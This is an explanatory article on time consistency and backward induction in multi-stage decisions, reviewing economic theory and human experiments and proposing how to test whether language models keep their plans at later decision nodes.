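# Time consistency and backward induction in language models: tests of multi-stage decision-making

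## What it means for a choice to match a plan

Time consistency, which economists also call dynamic consistency, means following one's plan at each later stage of a decision. Backward induction is a way of making the plan by working out the last choice first, then the choice before it, and so on back to the present. Economists, psychologists and philosophers have argued about such planning since the 1950s, and experimenters have tested whether people plan this way and follow their plans. Researchers now give similar problems to language models, which can state a plan for a task with many steps and then carry it out.

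Much of the discussion goes back to Strotz (1955), *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*. Strotz considered a person who plans her spending for years ahead but is free to reconsider later. He concluded that in general she will not follow the plan, even if her wants and means turn out just as she expected.

The proviso about expectations matters because people can depart from an earlier choice without being inconsistent. In a 1998 experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, about half the participants chose a healthy snack for the following week, but only about a fifth chose one when the day came. This could reflect weakness of will, but *Dynamic Preference “Reversals” and Time Inconsistency* (Strack and Taubinsky, 2021) shows that perfectly consistent people can produce the same kind of swing. Suppose that on the day each person has a 0.2 chance of feeling so full that the healthy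 snack is better by 5 units, and a 0.8 chance of finding the unhealthy one better by 1. A week ahead, the healthy snack is better on average by 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 units, yet on the day four people in five will switch. The paper also proves that where each person's preferences have a single peak, only a reversal that happens every time can rule out consistency. A fair test of time consistency must therefore ensure that the chooser learns nothing unforeseen between the plan and the choice.

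### The two-stage gamble

Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper on prospect theory uses a small two-stage problem that meets that condition and illustrates most of the ideas. In the first stage, the chooser has a 0.75 probability of leaving with nothing and a 0.25 probability of continuing. If she continues, she picks between 3,000 for certain and a gamble that pays 4,000 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing.

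The problem can be drawn as a tree that starts on the left with a circle, which marks a chance event. One branch from the circle ends immediately with nothing, and the other leads to a square, where the chooser makes a decision. One branch from the square ends in 3,000, and the other leads to a second circle, where chance determines whether she gets 4,000 or nothing. *Dynamic and Consequential Consistency of Choices Between Paths of Decision Trees* (Busemeyer, Weg and colleagues, 2000) calls the square a decision node, the circles event nodes and the end points terminal nodes. A plan names an action for every decision node that the chooser may reach. This tree has only one decision node, so she has two possible plans: gamble if she reaches it, or take the 3,000 if she reaches it.

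At the start, planning to gamble gives her a 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 chance of 4,000, and planning to take the sure sum gives her a 0.25 chance of 3,000. She may well prefer the gamble, since the two chances are close and 4,000 is much more than 3,000. Once she reaches the second stage, the comparison looks different because the 3,000 is certain. If she then takes it, she breaks her plan, and nothing she has learned justifies the change, since she knows only that she got through the first stage, which is the case her plan was made for.

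Expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk, rules out the switch. It assumes that a person values an option by multiplying the utility u of each outcome by its probability and adding the results. If the utility of nothing is zero, she prefers the gamble at the start when 0.20 × u(4,000) is greater than 0.25 × u(3,000). Dividing both sides by 0.25 gives 0.8 × u(4,000) greater than u(3,000), which is the condition for preferring the gamble on arrival, so the two rankings agree for any u.

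So a chooser will switch only if she treats probabilities in some other way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she multiplies each sum of money by a "decision weight": 1 for a certainty, 0.70 for a probability of 0.8, 0.30 for 0.25 and 0.26 for 0.20. At the start, the gamble is worth 0.26 × 4,000 = 1,040 to her and the sure sum is worth 0.30 × 3,000 = 900, so she plans to gamble. When she reaches the choice, the gamble is worth 0.70 × 4,000 = 2,800, so she takes the sure 3,000 instead.

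### Solving the problem from its end

Backward induction is easiest to see with a person who cares only about the average amount of money. Busemeyer and colleagues describe the method in steps that medical and business schools have taught for decades. The person first writes a value on every end point. Working backward, they then give each event node the probability-weighted average of what follows, and each decision node the best value that follows, cutting off the other branches. In the two-stage gamble, the last event node is worth 0.8 × 4,000 = 3,200, which is more than 3,000, so the person cuts off the sure sum. The whole tree is then worth 0.25 × 3,200 = 800.

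The calculation holds only if she does at the last node what she assumed she would do. If she changes her mind there, the 3,200 she carried back to the start was wrong, and any earlier choice based on it is no longer justified. Busemeyer and colleagues therefore treat time consistency as a precondition of the method.

With several players, the procedure is much the same. Apt and Simon (2022), in *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information*, present it as a short algorithm. It finds a node whose every branch ends the game, lets the player who moves there pick her best ending, copies that ending onto the node, deletes the branches, and repeats until only the starting node is left. They prove that the algorithm, run with every possible way of breaking ties, yields exactly the game's subgame-perfect equilibria. These are the sets of strategies in which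 no player can gain by deviating alone, in the whole game or in any part of it that starts at a node.

The phrase "any part of it" does real work, as their example of the ultimatum game makes plain. One player proposes how to split 100, and the other accepts or rejects; a rejection leaves both with nothing. Suppose the responder's strategy is to reject anything under half, and the proposer offers half. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. But consider the node that play never reaches, where the proposer has offered 40. Rejecting there costs the responder 40, so for a player who cares only about her own payoff the threat is empty. In the subgame-perfect equilibria the proposer keeps 100 or 99. (Real people often play neither, as Apt and Simon note.)

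In 1982, David Kreps and Robert Wilson stated the underlying idea in general form and named it sequential rationality. A player is sequentially rational if her choice at every node, including nodes she did not expect to reach, is the best one given her beliefs and what can still follow. The definition includes beliefs because in many games a player cannot tell which node she has reached. The centipede game illustrates a further dispute over whether players should expect one another to reason this way.

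### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

A person can be time-consistent without being sequentially rational. For example, someone who wants as much money as possible on average might plan to take the 3,000 if she gets through, and then do so. Her choice matches her plan, but at the decision node she gives up 200 in expected money. An experimenter who only compares plans with choices will not detect this mistake.

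In the reverse case, the chooser's decision weights make her switch. Strotz saw that what she should do then depends on whether she knows she will switch. If she does not know, she keeps making plans that she will not follow, and Strotz called such a person a "spendthrift". If she does know, she can restrict her later options in advance, or choose the best of the plans she will actually follow. McClennen (1990), in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, defends a further possibility, which is to do what one resolved to do. The literature now calls these three kinds of chooser naive, sophisticated and resolute.

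When the two-stage gamble is all they face, the naive and the sophisticated chooser both take the 3,000 if they reach the second stage. They differ in what they expect themselves to do there, and this shows once they have a decision to make before the first stage. For example, they might be able to pay 100 for a contract that forces them to gamble if they get through the first stage, or someone might offer them 950 in cash to stay out altogether.

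| | Naive | Sophisticated | Resolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she expects to do on arrival | Gamble | Take the 3,000 | Gamble |
| What she does on arrival | Takes the 3,000 | Takes the 3,000 | Gambles |
| Offer of a binding contract for 100 | Refuses it as needless | Buys it, and so gambles | Refuses it as needless |
| Offer of 950 to stay out | Refuses, and enters | Accepts | Refuses, and enters |

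The sophisticated chooser reasons backward. She knows that she will take the 3,000 if she enters, so entering is worth 900 to her, rather than the 1,040 it would be worth if she gambled. A contract binding her to gamble would restore the 1,040, so she would pay any price below 140 for it. She must be able to buy it before the first stage, because once she reaches the later choice she will prefer the 3,000 and refuse the contract even if it is free. If she is offered 950 not to enter, she accepts, because she does not believe she would gamble. She is sequentially rational, even though she turns down the plan that looked best at the start.

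Economists use this difference in willingness to pay to tell the types apart. For Le Yaouanq, naive people underestimate how often they will deviate, while sophisticated people choose exactly the right commitments. Comparing plans with choices is a less precise test, because the result depends on how the question is worded. If asked what she will do, the sophisticated chooser correctly predicts that she will take the 3,000, so only the naive chooser shows a mismatch. If asked which plan she would like to see carried out, the sophisticated chooser names the gamble, and the experimenter records a mismatch for her too.

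Experiments on people have not settled which type is most common. *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?* found that most subjects were naive or resolute, with slightly more naive than resolute, and that very few were sophisticated. In *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, Hey and Panaccione classified a majority of their subjects as resolute, a significant minority as sophisticated and rather few as naive.

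The same types of agent appear when the inconsistency comes from delay rather than risk. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) formally defines them for artificial agents and illustrates them with a gym membership. Buying the membership costs 1, exercising one step later costs 16, and the benefit, one step after that, is 30. The agent divides a reward t steps away by 1 + t. At the start, buying and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is more than the 0 from going home. Once the agent has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better. A resolute agent buys the membership and exercises, a naive one buys it and goes home, and a sophisticated one doesn't buy it because it foresees that it wouldn't exercise.

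Strotz had already worked out when this sort of conflict cannot arise. He defined the value, at date τ, of a stream of consumption as the sum over all dates t of λ(t − τ) × u, where u is the satisfaction at date t and λ is a weight that depends only on how far off t is. A person who reviews her plan at every date will confirm it each time if and only if λ(t) = kᵗ for some constant k, so that each extra year of delay shrinks the weight by the same proportion. In Strotz's example, the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 must be the same in 1957 as it was in 1956. Skalse and Abate add that the naive, sophisticated and resolute policies are all the same for an agent that discounts this way. Tests of whether people discount this way offer them a smaller sum soon or a larger sum later, and interpreting their answers requires two further notions, stationarity and time invariance.

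A plan can also fail when no preference has changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) takes an example from the philosopher John Broome. Abraham must choose between obeying God and saving his son, and he can rank neither above the other. Setting out for the mountain is permissible, and so is turning back at its foot. But doing both leaves him worse off than staying at home, because his son no longer trusts him. Someone who breaks a single plan may therefore only have lacked a settled ranking.

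### Does rationality require keeping the plan?

Decision theorists generally agree that the naive chooser makes a mistake somewhere. In the two-stage gamble, a trader can take her money without any risk. She starts with the plan to take the 3,000. Before the first stage, the trader charges her 100 to exchange it for the plan to gamble, which she values at 140 more. If she gets through, the trader charges another 100 to change it back, and she pays because she now values the sure sum at 200 more. She then ends with 2,800 instead of the 3,000 she would have had without trading. If she doesn't get through, she loses 100 instead of breaking even. Gustafsson (2022) uses such arguments, known as money pumps, to defend each of the axioms of expected utility theory.

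But this money pump exploits only naive choosers. A sophisticated chooser refuses the first exchange because she knows she would later reverse it, and a resolute one pays for the first exchange but refuses the second. If both avoid exploitation, it is unclear what is irrational about having preferences that switch.

Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, tried to show that such preferences are irrational in themselves. He starts from the hypothesis that "acts are valued by their consequences" (quoted in Levi 2012, *Consequentialism and sequential choice*). A one-off choice between a 0.20 chance of 4,000 and a 0.25 chance of 3,000 has the same consequences, with the same probabilities, as the two-stage problem. If only consequences count, a person who takes the chance of 4,000 in the one-off choice should also take it in the two-stage problem. Once she reaches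 the second stage, her options are 3,000 for certain or 4,000 with probability 0.8. Somebody who faced those options with no first stage would have the same possible consequences ahead of her, so she should choose in the same way. Whoever prefers 0.20 of 4,000 to 0.25 of 3,000 must therefore also prefer 0.8 of 4,000 to a certain 3,000. This is an instance of the independence axiom, the part of expected utility theory that the switching chooser violates. Hammond proves the general result for all decision trees, and derives expected utility by adding an assumption of continuity.

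The argument requires both time consistency and consequentialism, the usual name for the requirement that a chooser at a node should ignore branches that can no longer happen. Busemeyer and colleagues stress that these are logically independent, so a person with switching preferences can keep either by giving up the other. The sophisticated chooser gives up the idea that her later self will share her present preferences. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, gives up consequentialism.

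In Machina's view, a risk that someone has run but that did not materialise is gone in the sense that she has consumed it, but it is still relevant to her later choices. He gives the example of a mother with one treat and two children. She does not mind which child gets it, but she prefers tossing a coin to giving it to either outright. The coin favours her daughter. Her son points out that she preferred a toss to simply giving his sister the treat, and asks her to toss again. If only the future counted, he would be right, and right again after the next toss. She replies that he has had his chance. Similarly, in the two-stage gamble, a person who has come through a 0.75 risk of getting nothing still evaluates the whole prospect, comparing a 0.20 chance of 4,000 with a 0.25 chance of 3,000. When she reaches the second stage, she still prefers to gamble and does so.

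McClennen's defence appeals to the chooser's earlier resolution, not to the risk. A resolute chooser fits her present choice to what she decided earlier, even if she would take the 3,000 in a fresh choice between the same options. The argument for this is practical, since a rational person should not have to pay someone else to make her do what she could simply do herself. By the standard she held at the start, the resolute chooser gets a prospect worth 1,040, while the sophisticated one gets 900, or 1,040 less whatever she pays for the contract.

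Strotz wrote that it is not rational to obey a plan merely because it was the best one at an earlier date, if it is not the best one now. On this view, the person at the decision node has no obligation to the person who made the plan. McClennen's reply has force only if the person choosing still cares how the whole sequence turns out. She presumably does when the stakes are money and the delay is a few minutes, but the reply is much weaker when years have passed and her aims have changed.

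The obvious objection to Machina is that his view lets two people with identical futures choose differently because one of them survived a risk that can no longer hurt her. A follower of Hammond can also account for the mother's case by describing its consequences more fully, so that a treat after a fair toss is a different outcome from a treat without one. But if any feature of the past can be part of an outcome's description, the theory rules out very little, and the chooser who switches can justify her switch in the same way.

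The underlying disagreement is about what a person's ends are. If she cares only about outcomes, and prospects are just ways of reaching them, it is hard to see why a branch she can no longer reach should matter. If she also cares about the risks themselves, Hammond's first step already assumes what she denies. Game theorists have mostly adopted Hammond's assumption without arguing for it, and *Consequentialism in dynamic games* observes that they rarely discuss it explicitly. Both sides, however, would fault someone who states a plan to gamble and then takes the 3,000, because Hammond would have her rank the options the same way at both stages, and Machina and McClennen would have her gamble.

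## The decision-tree experiment with people, and how to run it on a language model

To find out whether people plan to gamble and then take the sure sum, an experimenter needs two answers about the same decision node, one in advance and one on arrival. Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden ran the first experiment of this kind in 1998. Each participant made one choice, in one version of the problem. Of the 51 people who chose in advance, 57 per cent took the gamble, compared with 38 per cent of the 50 who saw only the last stage. Busemeyer and colleagues point out that a comparison between groups cannot show how often individuals contradict themselves, so in five experiments with 208 students they put the same choice to each participant in several ways.

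### Five experiments on one tree

In the main version, the tree has five decision nodes. At each of the first four, the participant can stop and take 4 cents, or pay 1 cent to go on. If she pays, a spinner on the screen lets her continue with probability 0.84 and otherwise ends the trial with nothing. The chance of passing all four spins is 0.84⁴, or about one half. At the last node, she chooses between 50 cents for certain and a gamble with equal chances of a $1.20 prize and a punishment of 10 to 50 addition problems, which she must finish before the next trial starts.

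The students chose at this last node in three ways. For a planned choice, they said at the start what they wanted done there, and the computer carried it out if they reached the node. For a final choice, they worked through the tree on another trial and chose when they reached the node. For an isolated choice, the computer removed everything before the node.

Each pair of forms tests one principle. Dynamic consistency requires the planned and final choices to agree. Consequential consistency requires the isolated and final choices to agree, so the path to the final decision should make no difference. Strategic consistency requires the planned and isolated choices to agree, which follows if the other two principles hold. People also change their answers when they see the same question twice, so the experimenters repeated every form and measured how often that happened.

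In three of the experiments, the two choices in a pair were at least 15 trials, or about half an hour, apart. The table gives the share of pairs in which the answer changed.

| Pair of choices | Purdue students | Indiana students | Indiana students, larger stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned and planned again | 23% | 31% | 29% |
| Isolated and isolated again | 26% | 32% | 29% |
| Final and final again | 18% | 28% | 20% |
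| Isolated and final (consequential) | 23% | 32% | 31% |
| Planned and isolated (strategic) | 33% | 44% | 40% |
| Planned and final (dynamic) | 31% | 45% | 37% |

Students gave different answers to identical questions 18 to 32 per cent of the time, so the figures in the last row, about a third or more, probably overstate how often they broke their plans. Across all the experiments, the dynamic mismatch rate was about 8 percentage points above the baseline rate for identical questions, the strategic rate 10 points and the consequential rate 1 point. The dynamic and strategic excesses were statistically significant for all three sets of students, but the consequential excess was not significant for any of them.

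The students broke their plans more often than chance would explain, but how they reached the last node made little difference to their choices. Machina's ideal chooser, by contrast, keeps her plan because the past still matters to her. Indiana students took the gamble in 48 per cent of final choices and 43 per cent of isolated ones. With larger stakes, the figures were 50 and 44 per cent. Neither difference was significant, but few trials reached the last node, so the experiment could have missed a small effect of the route taken.

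The direction of the switches also varied. At Indiana, 65 per cent of the 147 switches between plan and final choice went from the gamble to the sure sum. At Purdue, 48 per cent of the 48 switches did, so the split there was about equal. Busemeyer and colleagues explain this with a theory in which the attraction of the prize and the dread of the punishment both grow as the last node gets closer. If dread grows faster, the gamble can look good at the start of the tree and bad at the end. If both grow at the same rate, preferences are weaker further from the last node but don't reverse. The theory predicted in advance that planned choices would differ from the other two kinds, but not which students would show more dread. The suggestion that engineers mind arithmetic less came after the results.

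Delay could instead explain the pattern, because a planned gamble pays out about a minute later than one chosen on arrival. The experiment with larger stakes, where the sure sum was between $7 and $11, removed this difference by making all payments at the end of the session, and the pattern stayed the same.

Another weakness is that only some participants made a final choice. The spinner eliminated many, but others stopped and took their 4 cents, and those who continued may have been unusually keen on what came next. The strategic comparison shows the gap just as clearly and avoids this problem, because everyone can make both a planned and an isolated choice.

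The other two experiments put the plan and the final choice in the same trial and let participants change their minds. The mismatch on repeated questions fell from about 30 to about 20 per cent, and the dynamic excess fell from 8 points to 5. Busemeyer and colleagues attribute this to memory, since participants could easily repeat an answer they had given a minute earlier.

### Plans to stop after losses

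In that tree, hardly any money changes hands before the last node. *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice* (Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues, 2023) studied longer runs of gambles in which wins and losses build up. Participants could make up to 26 bets of 50 cents, each with an even chance of doubling the stake or losing it. One group of 99 people decided round by round. Another 99 first set a total gain and a total loss at which the program would stop their betting, and could not change these limits later.

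Among the planners who went on to bet, 84 per cent set a tighter limit on losses than on gains. The average limits were $4.20 for losses and $7.99 for gains, so they planned to stop early when losing and continue when winning. By contrast, people who decided round by round were over 20 percentage points more likely to continue after losing the first bet than after winning it.

As in the 1998 experiment, the planners and the choosers were different people. The two groups also differed in who agreed to start betting, which could distort the comparison. Heimer and colleagues therefore recalculated the results, assuming that everyone who stayed out of the round-by-round game would have planned to stop after losses, and still found a clear difference.

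They also had records of 187,521 traders from an online brokerage that required everyone who opened a position to set a limit on gains and a limit on losses. Of these traders, 46 per cent usually set a tighter limit on losses than on gains, and 32 per cent usually did the opposite. But when a position lost money, the most common response was to move the loss limit further away, and when it made money, traders mostly sold before it reached the gain limit. These records show the plan and the behaviour of the same person, but traders may have learned something about the market in the meantime, which would justify a change of plan.

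Heimer and colleagues explain the reversal with a version of prospect theory, which two bets can illustrate. Someone who bets a sum G and plans to stop if she loses and bet again if she wins has a 1/4 chance of ending 2G ahead, a 1/4 chance of breaking even and a 1/2 chance of losing G. If she gives small probabilities too much weight, the chance of winning 2G makes this plan attractive. If she wins the first bet, she can keep G or take an even chance of 2G or nothing. The chance of 2G is no longer small enough for her to overweight, so her caution about gains leads her to stop. If she loses, another bet offers an even chance of getting back to zero, and she takes it because people who are cautious about gains often take risks to escape a loss. She therefore breaks the plan whether she wins or loses, although she knew from the start that either could happen.

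Some participants seem to have foreseen this. Those with binding limits were 13 percentage points more likely to start betting than those without any. In a separate study of 149 people, though, some had limits they could override, and 80.7 per cent of those who reached such a limit kept taking risks. People with these limits had been about as willing to start as people with binding ones, so they apparently trusted the weaker limits too much.

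Models have produced language that resembles this behaviour. In some responses to the slot-machine task of *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025), the model adopted a new goal of recovering the original sum right after a loss, and used it to justify a much larger bet. All six models used more such phrases when the prompt told them to set themselves a target. However, counting phrases cannot show time inconsistency, because it doesn't compare a model's plan with its choice.

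### The same design for a model

Some researchers compare a model's declared plans with its later actions, but nobody appears to have published a test using the full design, with planned, final and isolated choices on the same problem. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a similar task, in which a model decides up to twenty times whether to wait for a larger payoff. The design needs few changes to work with a language model. The two-stage gamble can be used, preferably with new amounts, because models have probably read about the original ones. The test has four steps.

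1. **Elicit the plan.** The first prompt describes the whole tree and asks which option a program should carry out if the model gets through the first stage. (In experiments on games, economists call this way of asking the strategy method.) The prompt should not ask for a forecast, which a sophisticated chooser would get right.
2. **Resolve the chance event.** The experimenter's program makes the draw and continues only with the runs that get through. The draw doesn't depend on the plan, so dropping the other runs does not bias the result. At a probability of 0.25, about 1,200 plans yield 300 arrivals.
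3. **Present the node.** The second prompt reports that the first stage went well and asks for a choice, with the same amounts and the same wording of the options. If the model can see its plan, the prompt should add that a random draw will decide which of the two answers counts, as Busemeyer and colleagues told their participants.
4. **Compare.** The experimenter sets the planned choices against the final ones, and both against isolated choices from prompts that contain only the last stage.

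The isolated choice helps locate the cause of a mismatch between planned and final choices. If final and isolated choices agree and planned ones differ, the model chooses differently when planning ahead than when it is at the node, as the students did. If planned and isolated choices agree and final ones differ, telling the model that it got through has changed its answer. If the model follows Machina, its planned and final choices would agree with each other but not with the isolated ones.

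Each conversation should contain only one trial. To save money, an experimenter might skip the draw and always tell the model that it got through. If one conversation contained ten such trials, an event with a stated probability of 0.25 would appear to happen ten times in a row. That would be good evidence against the stated probabilities, and the test requires that the model get no new information.

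#### Should the model see its plan?

A language model carries nothing over from one call to the next except the text that the experimenter repeats in the prompt. The model therefore has access to its earlier plan when it chooses only if the experimenter continues the same context instead of starting a fresh one.

Seeing the plan probably makes agreement more likely, as remembering it did for the students. Okoone's *LLMs exhibit volatile confidence dynamics*, a company blog post, describes a study in which models that could see their first answer changed it less often. Neuroscience News reports that after GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, it expressed an attitude closer to the essay. The shift was larger when the prompt gave it the illusion of choosing its side. The text a model continues from may also affect planning itself. *Large Language Models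 Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) emphasises that models learn from text written by people but work from their own text while answering.

In a fresh context, the experiment tests whether the model ranks the options the same way at both stages. It cannot detect a resolute chooser, because the model can't keep to a plan it doesn't know about. In a continued context, the model can be resolute, but it may also just copy its earlier answer. One way to separate these is to start a fresh call and attribute a plan to another participant. A resolute chooser has no reason to follow someone else's plan, so a model that follows it as often as its own is probably responding to the text. The experimenter should also record whether the second call includes the model's reasoning trace or only its answer, because the trace may contain arguments for the plan.

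#### Should the state be stated or reached?

The easiest way to put a model at a decision node is to tell it that it is there. Busemeyer and colleagues had their students go through the stages of the tree, because they wanted to compare imagined events with real ones. Telling a model "you got through the first stage" is closer to asking a person to imagine it. The alternative is an environment where the model pays for each step, receives the result of each draw and reaches the node through its own actions. A delay is harder to reproduce, because a model can be told that a month has passed but it has not waited.

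Both versions reach the model as text, but the difference between them may still matter. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compares explicit gambles, where the prompt states the odds, with implicit ones, where the model has to infer them from a sample of outcomes. Models trained to reason before answering chose much the same way in both. Leading conversational models behaved less like textbook maximisers and more like people as the sample shrank. Agreement between planned and final choices in a purely verbal test may therefore not carry over to a model that has to make each choice as it moves through the tree.

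If money changes hands along the way, the prompt must also make clear whether a loss has actually been paid. *Representation Without Control* (2026) recounts Imas's finding that people take more risk after a loss on paper and less after one they have paid, and tests language models for the same effect. In the second prompt, "you are down 50" could describe either kind of loss, while "You have paid 50, and the account is closed" makes clear that the loss has been paid. The prompt that asks for the plan has to describe the loss in the same way, or the two answers will concern different problems.

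#### Balancing order and labels

Suppose a model always picks whichever option is listed first, regardless of risk. It will seem to break every plan if the gamble is listed first in the planning prompt and second at the node, and it will seem perfectly consistent if the gamble is listed first both times.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) shows why averages can hide the effect of option order. The study gave 30 models 960 prompts each about rewards at different dates, and varied the order of the options, their labels and the context. Two models can both choose the later reward 40 per cent of the time, one because it responds to the dates and the other because it responds to position. To balance these effects, the experimenter should use every combination of option order at the two stages equally often, and do the same with the labels. A model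 that always picks the first option will then choose the gamble in half of the plans and half of the final choices, which looks like indifference, so the experimenter also has to report the results for each order separately.

#### Offering commitment

The experimenter can also let the model give up points to commit to a plan before the first stage. The program then carries out the plan without prompting the model again. As with people, this tests whether the model foresees that it would otherwise switch from its plan. Following Heimer and colleagues, the experimenter can compare how often the model enters the gamble with no plan, with a plan it can revise, and with a binding plan.

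A model may accept the contract simply because committing to a plan sounds prudent. To control for this, an experimenter can offer the same contract where one option at the later node is better in every respect, so there is nothing to guard against. If the model still buys it, its purchases are weak evidence that it foresees a change of mind. It is also unclear what points are worth to a model, whereas the students had real cents and arithmetic at stake.

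### How much mismatch comes from noise

Language models usually pick their words at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Suppose a model chooses the gamble in 80 per cent of calls, both when it plans and when it reaches the node. In two independent calls, the probability that it plans to gamble but then chooses the sure sum is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and the reverse is equally likely. The mismatch rate is therefore 32 per cent, even though the model's preferences have not changed.

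Let p be the probability that the model plans to gamble and q the probability that it gambles on arrival. A plan and a final choice sampled independently disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p), which is the expected mismatch rate. Repeating the planning question gives a baseline of 2p(1 − p), and repeating the final question gives 2q(1 − q). Subtracting the average of the two baselines from the mismatch rate leaves (p − q)².

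This makes the mismatch rate a poor way to detect a change in preference across independent calls. If the share of gambles falls from 80 per cent in the plans to 60 per cent on arrival, the mismatch rate is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 44 per cent. The baseline is 32 per cent for a constant share of 80 and 48 per cent for a constant share of 60, which average 40. The large change in preference therefore adds only 4 points to the mismatch rate, which is easy to miss, whereas comparing 80 with 60 shows it immediately. Counting mismatches is more useful with people, because individuals who switch in opposite directions cancel out in the group's average but not in the count. This is why the Purdue students' planned and final shares were close, at 62 and 67 per cent, even though the students switched so often.

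Estimating the shares takes many calls. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) used 30 responses per model under identical conditions, enough to show that noise differs between models. In two tasks, the decisions of xAI's Grok 4 varied noticeably more than those of other models even when it reported similar levels of risk. But with 30 calls at each stage and a true share of 80 per cent, the standard error of the difference between two stages is about 10 percentage points, so only a shift of 20 points or more would stand out. An experimenter needs about 290 calls per stage to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall from 80 to 70 per cent.

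Turning the randomness off, so that the model always gives its most probable answer, hides the problem without solving it. If the probability of choosing the gamble falls from 51 to 49 per cent, the change looks like a complete reversal, while a fall from 95 to 55 per cent doesn't show up at all.

When a model gives both answers in a continued context, they are not independent, so the formula no longer applies. Busemeyer and colleagues had the same problem when participants planned and chose in one trial. For their baseline, they asked for the plan twice within a trial and had the participant watch four spins in between. The equivalent for a model is to ask for the plan, insert a neutral message of similar length, and ask for the plan again.

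### In what sense two calls are one decision-maker

A student who answers twice brings her memories and her interest in the money to both answers. Two calls to the same model need only share its weights (the numbers fixed in training) and any text that appears in both prompts. The experimenter can at least keep the model version, standing instructions and sampling settings the same, since changing any of them could alter the answer and be mistaken for inconsistency.

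Even then, the model may approach a problem differently in two calls. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) describes a model in a game as drawing one hypothesis about its opponent at random and then choosing the best reply to it, so it can act differently in two calls if it draws different hypotheses. The two-stage gamble has no opponent, but the model might treat it as an exercise in averages in one call and as a request for cautious advice in another. The mismatch would then come from the different readings, and the model might rank the options consistently under either one.

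One answer is to treat the model, together with its fixed instructions, as the decision-maker. It is time-consistent if its probability of choosing each option is the same when it plans as when it reaches the decision. Fresh calls then resemble the groups in the 1998 experiment, with each call standing for a different person from the same population. In that experiment, equal shares choosing an option could have concealed people who switched in opposite directions. With fresh calls, there is no continuing individual who could switch, so only the shares can be compared.

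One can also treat the conversation as the decision-maker. It contains both the plan and the choice, and a model that departs from a plan it can read contradicts itself much as a person does. This is the natural view of an assistant that plans and carries out a task in one session.

Many systems instead write a plan in one session and execute it in another. Such a system might pay to enter the two-stage gamble because it plans to take the risk, but then take the sure sum in one run out of five. If so, it may have paid too much, whether a changed preference or noise caused the switch.

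## Choices between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later

In the two-stage gamble, a chooser may change her mind because the first risk is over. Delay can also change a choice. Someone who plans to wait for the larger of two payments may take the smaller one when it falls due. Researchers usually test for this by asking people, and now language models, to choose between payments such as 100 today and 110 tomorrow. The answers measure how patient the chooser is, but researchers can use them to draw conclusions about time consistency only with an extra assumption, which they often leave unstated.

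### Three discount formulas

A discount function D(t) gives the weight a person puts on a reward t days away, so a sum x received in t days is worth D(t) × x to her now. Economists mostly use one of three formulas for D(t).

- Exponential: D(t) = δᵗ, where δ is a number between 0 and 1. Strotz showed that only this form guarantees a plan that is never revised.
- Hyperbolic: D(t) = 1/(1 + kt), where a larger k means less patience. The value falls quickly at first and then more slowly.
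- Beta-delta, also called quasi-hyperbolic: D(0) = 1, and D(t) = β × δᵗ for every later date. If β is below 1, everything that is not immediate loses a fixed share of its value. Economists call this present bias.

Suppose β is 0.7 and δ is close enough to 1 to ignore over a month. A payment of 110 tomorrow is then worth 0.7 × 110 = 77, so the person takes 100 today. If both payments are delayed by 30 days, the 100 is worth 0.7 × 100 = 70 and the 110 is still worth 77, so she prefers 110 in 31 days to 100 in 30. An exponential discounter cannot reverse her ranking like this, because the extra 30 days multiply both values by the same δ³⁰.

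The hyperbolic formula also produces reversals. With k at 0.013 per day, which *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* gives as a human benchmark, 130 in 30 days is worth 130/1.39 = 93.5, so 100 today is better. If both sums are delayed by another 60 days, the 100 is worth 56.2 and the 130 is worth 59.9, so the larger sum is better.

### Three questions, two dates

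The person with a β of 0.7 has so far answered two questions on the same day, and her answers do not contradict each other. They imply that she will abandon her plan in 30 days and take the 100 only if she will favour immediate money as much then as she does now. *Time Consistency* (Halevy, 2015) shows where this assumption enters. Three questions make the argument easier to follow.

| Question | Date of the choice | Options |
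|---|---|---|
| A | Today | 100 today, or 110 tomorrow |
| B | Today | 100 in 30 days, or 110 in 31 days |
| C | 30 days from now | 100 on that day, or 110 on the next |

Stationarity requires the same ranking in A and B, where only the payment dates differ. Time invariance requires the same ranking in A and C, where the choice and payment dates all shift by the same amount. Time consistency requires the same ranking in B and C, where only the date of the choice differs.

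Any two of these properties imply the third. If A matches B and A matches C, then B matches C, and the other two cases work the same way. Halevy proves this for all amounts and delays. So a reversal between A and B shows time inconsistency only if the chooser is time-invariant, and checking that requires questioning her on more than one day.

A student can switch from the smaller sum in question A to the larger sum in question B without being inconsistent over time. If she does not fully trust the experimenter to come back tomorrow, she takes the 100 in question A. In question B both payments are uncertain, so she prefers the 110. After 30 days the experimenter has turned up as promised, and she waits for the 110 as planned. Matching answers on the first day also do not guarantee consistency. Another student chooses the 110 in both A and B, runs out of cash during the month, and takes the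 100 in question C.

Halevy found both kinds of student at the University of British Columbia. In weekly economics tutorials, students chose between $100 and a payment one week later that ranged from $99 to $110. They first made these choices twice, once with the $100 paid immediately and once with it paid in four weeks. Four weeks later, when the $100 in the second set was due immediately, they made that set of choices again without seeing their earlier answers. A coin toss decided whether the old or the new answers counted. The amount at which a student switched to the later payment measured her patience, and comparing her three switching points showed which properties held for her.

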